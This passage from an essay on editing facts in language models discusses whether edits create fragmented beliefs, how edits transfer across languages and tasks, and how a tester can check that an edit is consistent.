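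When Howe and Wingate gave the codes identical internal representations at the start of training, the penalty disappeared. So a shared solution exists, but ordinary training didn't find it. Adding translations between the codes to the training data mostly didn't help, although the models learned to translate almost perfectly. In a model with about 1 billion parameters and eight codes, translations helped only once they made up half of the training data.

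They also trained a 35-million-parameter model on facts about 15,000 invented people, written both as biographies and as questions and answers. It answered nearly all the questions correctly but recalled only 18.8% of the facts when completing biographies. A model trained on the biographies alone recalled 83.8%. In this case the two formats competed for limited space in the model.

These models were small, and Howe and Wingate say the problem might disappear at larger scales. But they cite a 2025 finding that leading models, when answering without reasoning, consistently failed to recall a fact in other languages if it appeared in only one language's Wikipedia. They also cite a 2026 finding that leading models can recite many facts in a passage like a Wikipedia article but not in answer to a question. Those models have stored the facts, so the natural explanation is that they fail to retrieve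 them when questioned.

Similarly, edits made in English can carry over poorly to other languages, such as Urdu. The model may store the fact separately for each language, so that an English edit doesn't change the copy it uses in Urdu. Or it may have a single new belief that Urdu prompts fail to retrieve. A hint in Urdu that names neither answer would help distinguish these explanations.

Being able to translate a fact is therefore not enough, because a model might correctly translate "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" into Urdu and still answer "Paris" when asked in Urdu where the tower is.

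### Whether fragments excuse any failure

If a tester can add a fragment whenever a model contradicts itself, no model will ever count as inconsistent. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that appealing to fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain. According to the theory, a belief guides you when its fragment is active. But if "active" just means that the fragment is guiding you, this is trivial. And if psychologists find out what makes people use a belief in one situation and not another, Norby thinks those findings will be enough to explain the behaviour without fragments.

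He also argues that the theory can't distinguish believing something from accepting it for a limited purpose. If someone tells you that "the man with the gold tooth" stole his hat, you may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, even if you know the tooth isn't gold. You then act in some contexts as if it were gold, which is all the theory requires of a belief. The inverse-cube model may likewise be accepting the inverse-cube law only to solve problems.

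The best reply is that the theory must predict which contexts share a fragment. Elga and Rayo say the tasks in their tables must be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description of behaviour. An editor can turn this into a test by sorting contexts into a few groups and then predicting the model's answers to new prompts.

Suppose the model answers "Rome" to nine out of ten new trivia prompts and one out of ten new requests for directions, and "Paris" to the rest. If we predict "Rome" for trivia and "Paris" for directions, we get 18 of the 20 answers right. If we assume a single belief and predict the same city every time, we get only 10 right. Grouping the prompts this way therefore improves our predictions. But if the model answers "Rome" to five prompts of each kind, the grouping doesn't help, and we have no reason to believe in these two fragments. Giving every prompt its own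 fragment would fit the old answers perfectly but predict nothing about new ones.

Norby is right that the word "fragment" adds little once we know the groups, but that doesn't matter much to an editor, who mainly needs to know where the edit worked. His point about acceptance is more serious, and prediction alone doesn't answer it. The tester also has to challenge the model within each group by asking whether the claim is really true, because a model that only accepts the claim for some purpose should then give it up.

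Smolin and Wilder found that a single hidden number was enough to predict capable models' answers in their tests. In the hardest test, they fitted their formula to two subject areas and two ways of framing decisions, then predicted answers in a third area with a third framing. The predictions remained highly accurate for the best models. This result may not carry over to facts stored in the weights. But if one number is enough to predict a model's answers before an edit, and each group of contexts needs its own number afterwards, the edit has probably split the belief.

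### When to require a single body of belief

A unified model isn't always better. Egan argues that if some of your beliefs come from an unreliable source, it can be rational to keep them separate so that they don't affect the rest. Having a well-supported belief in some contexts is also better than having it in none. A driver in Baltimore doesn't need to think about the streets of New Brunswick, as long as the right information is available in each place.

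An editor may therefore want a fragment, so that the model uses a claim in some contexts and not in others. If the tower is in Rome only in a novel that the model is helping to write, the model should use that claim only when working on the novel. The same goes for a false claim that researchers implant for an experiment, if they can limit it to the experiment. In both cases, the edit would fail if the model also used the claim to answer ordinary questions.

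An editor who makes an authorized correction to the dose of a medicine should require the model to have consistent beliefs about that medicine in every context where people might rely on them. A model that gives the right dose in a quiz but the old one in a treatment plan, or the right one in English but the old one in Urdu, doesn't meet this standard.

Contradictions also matter when a model combines its answers. A travel agent built on the edited model might book a hotel in Rome because the edit places the Eiffel Tower there, then buy Paris metro tickets to reach it. Each step makes sense within its own fragment of the model's beliefs, but the customer has to use both the hotel and the tickets. For the same reason, a tester should always count a contradiction within one reply as a failure, even if its two halves involve different tasks.
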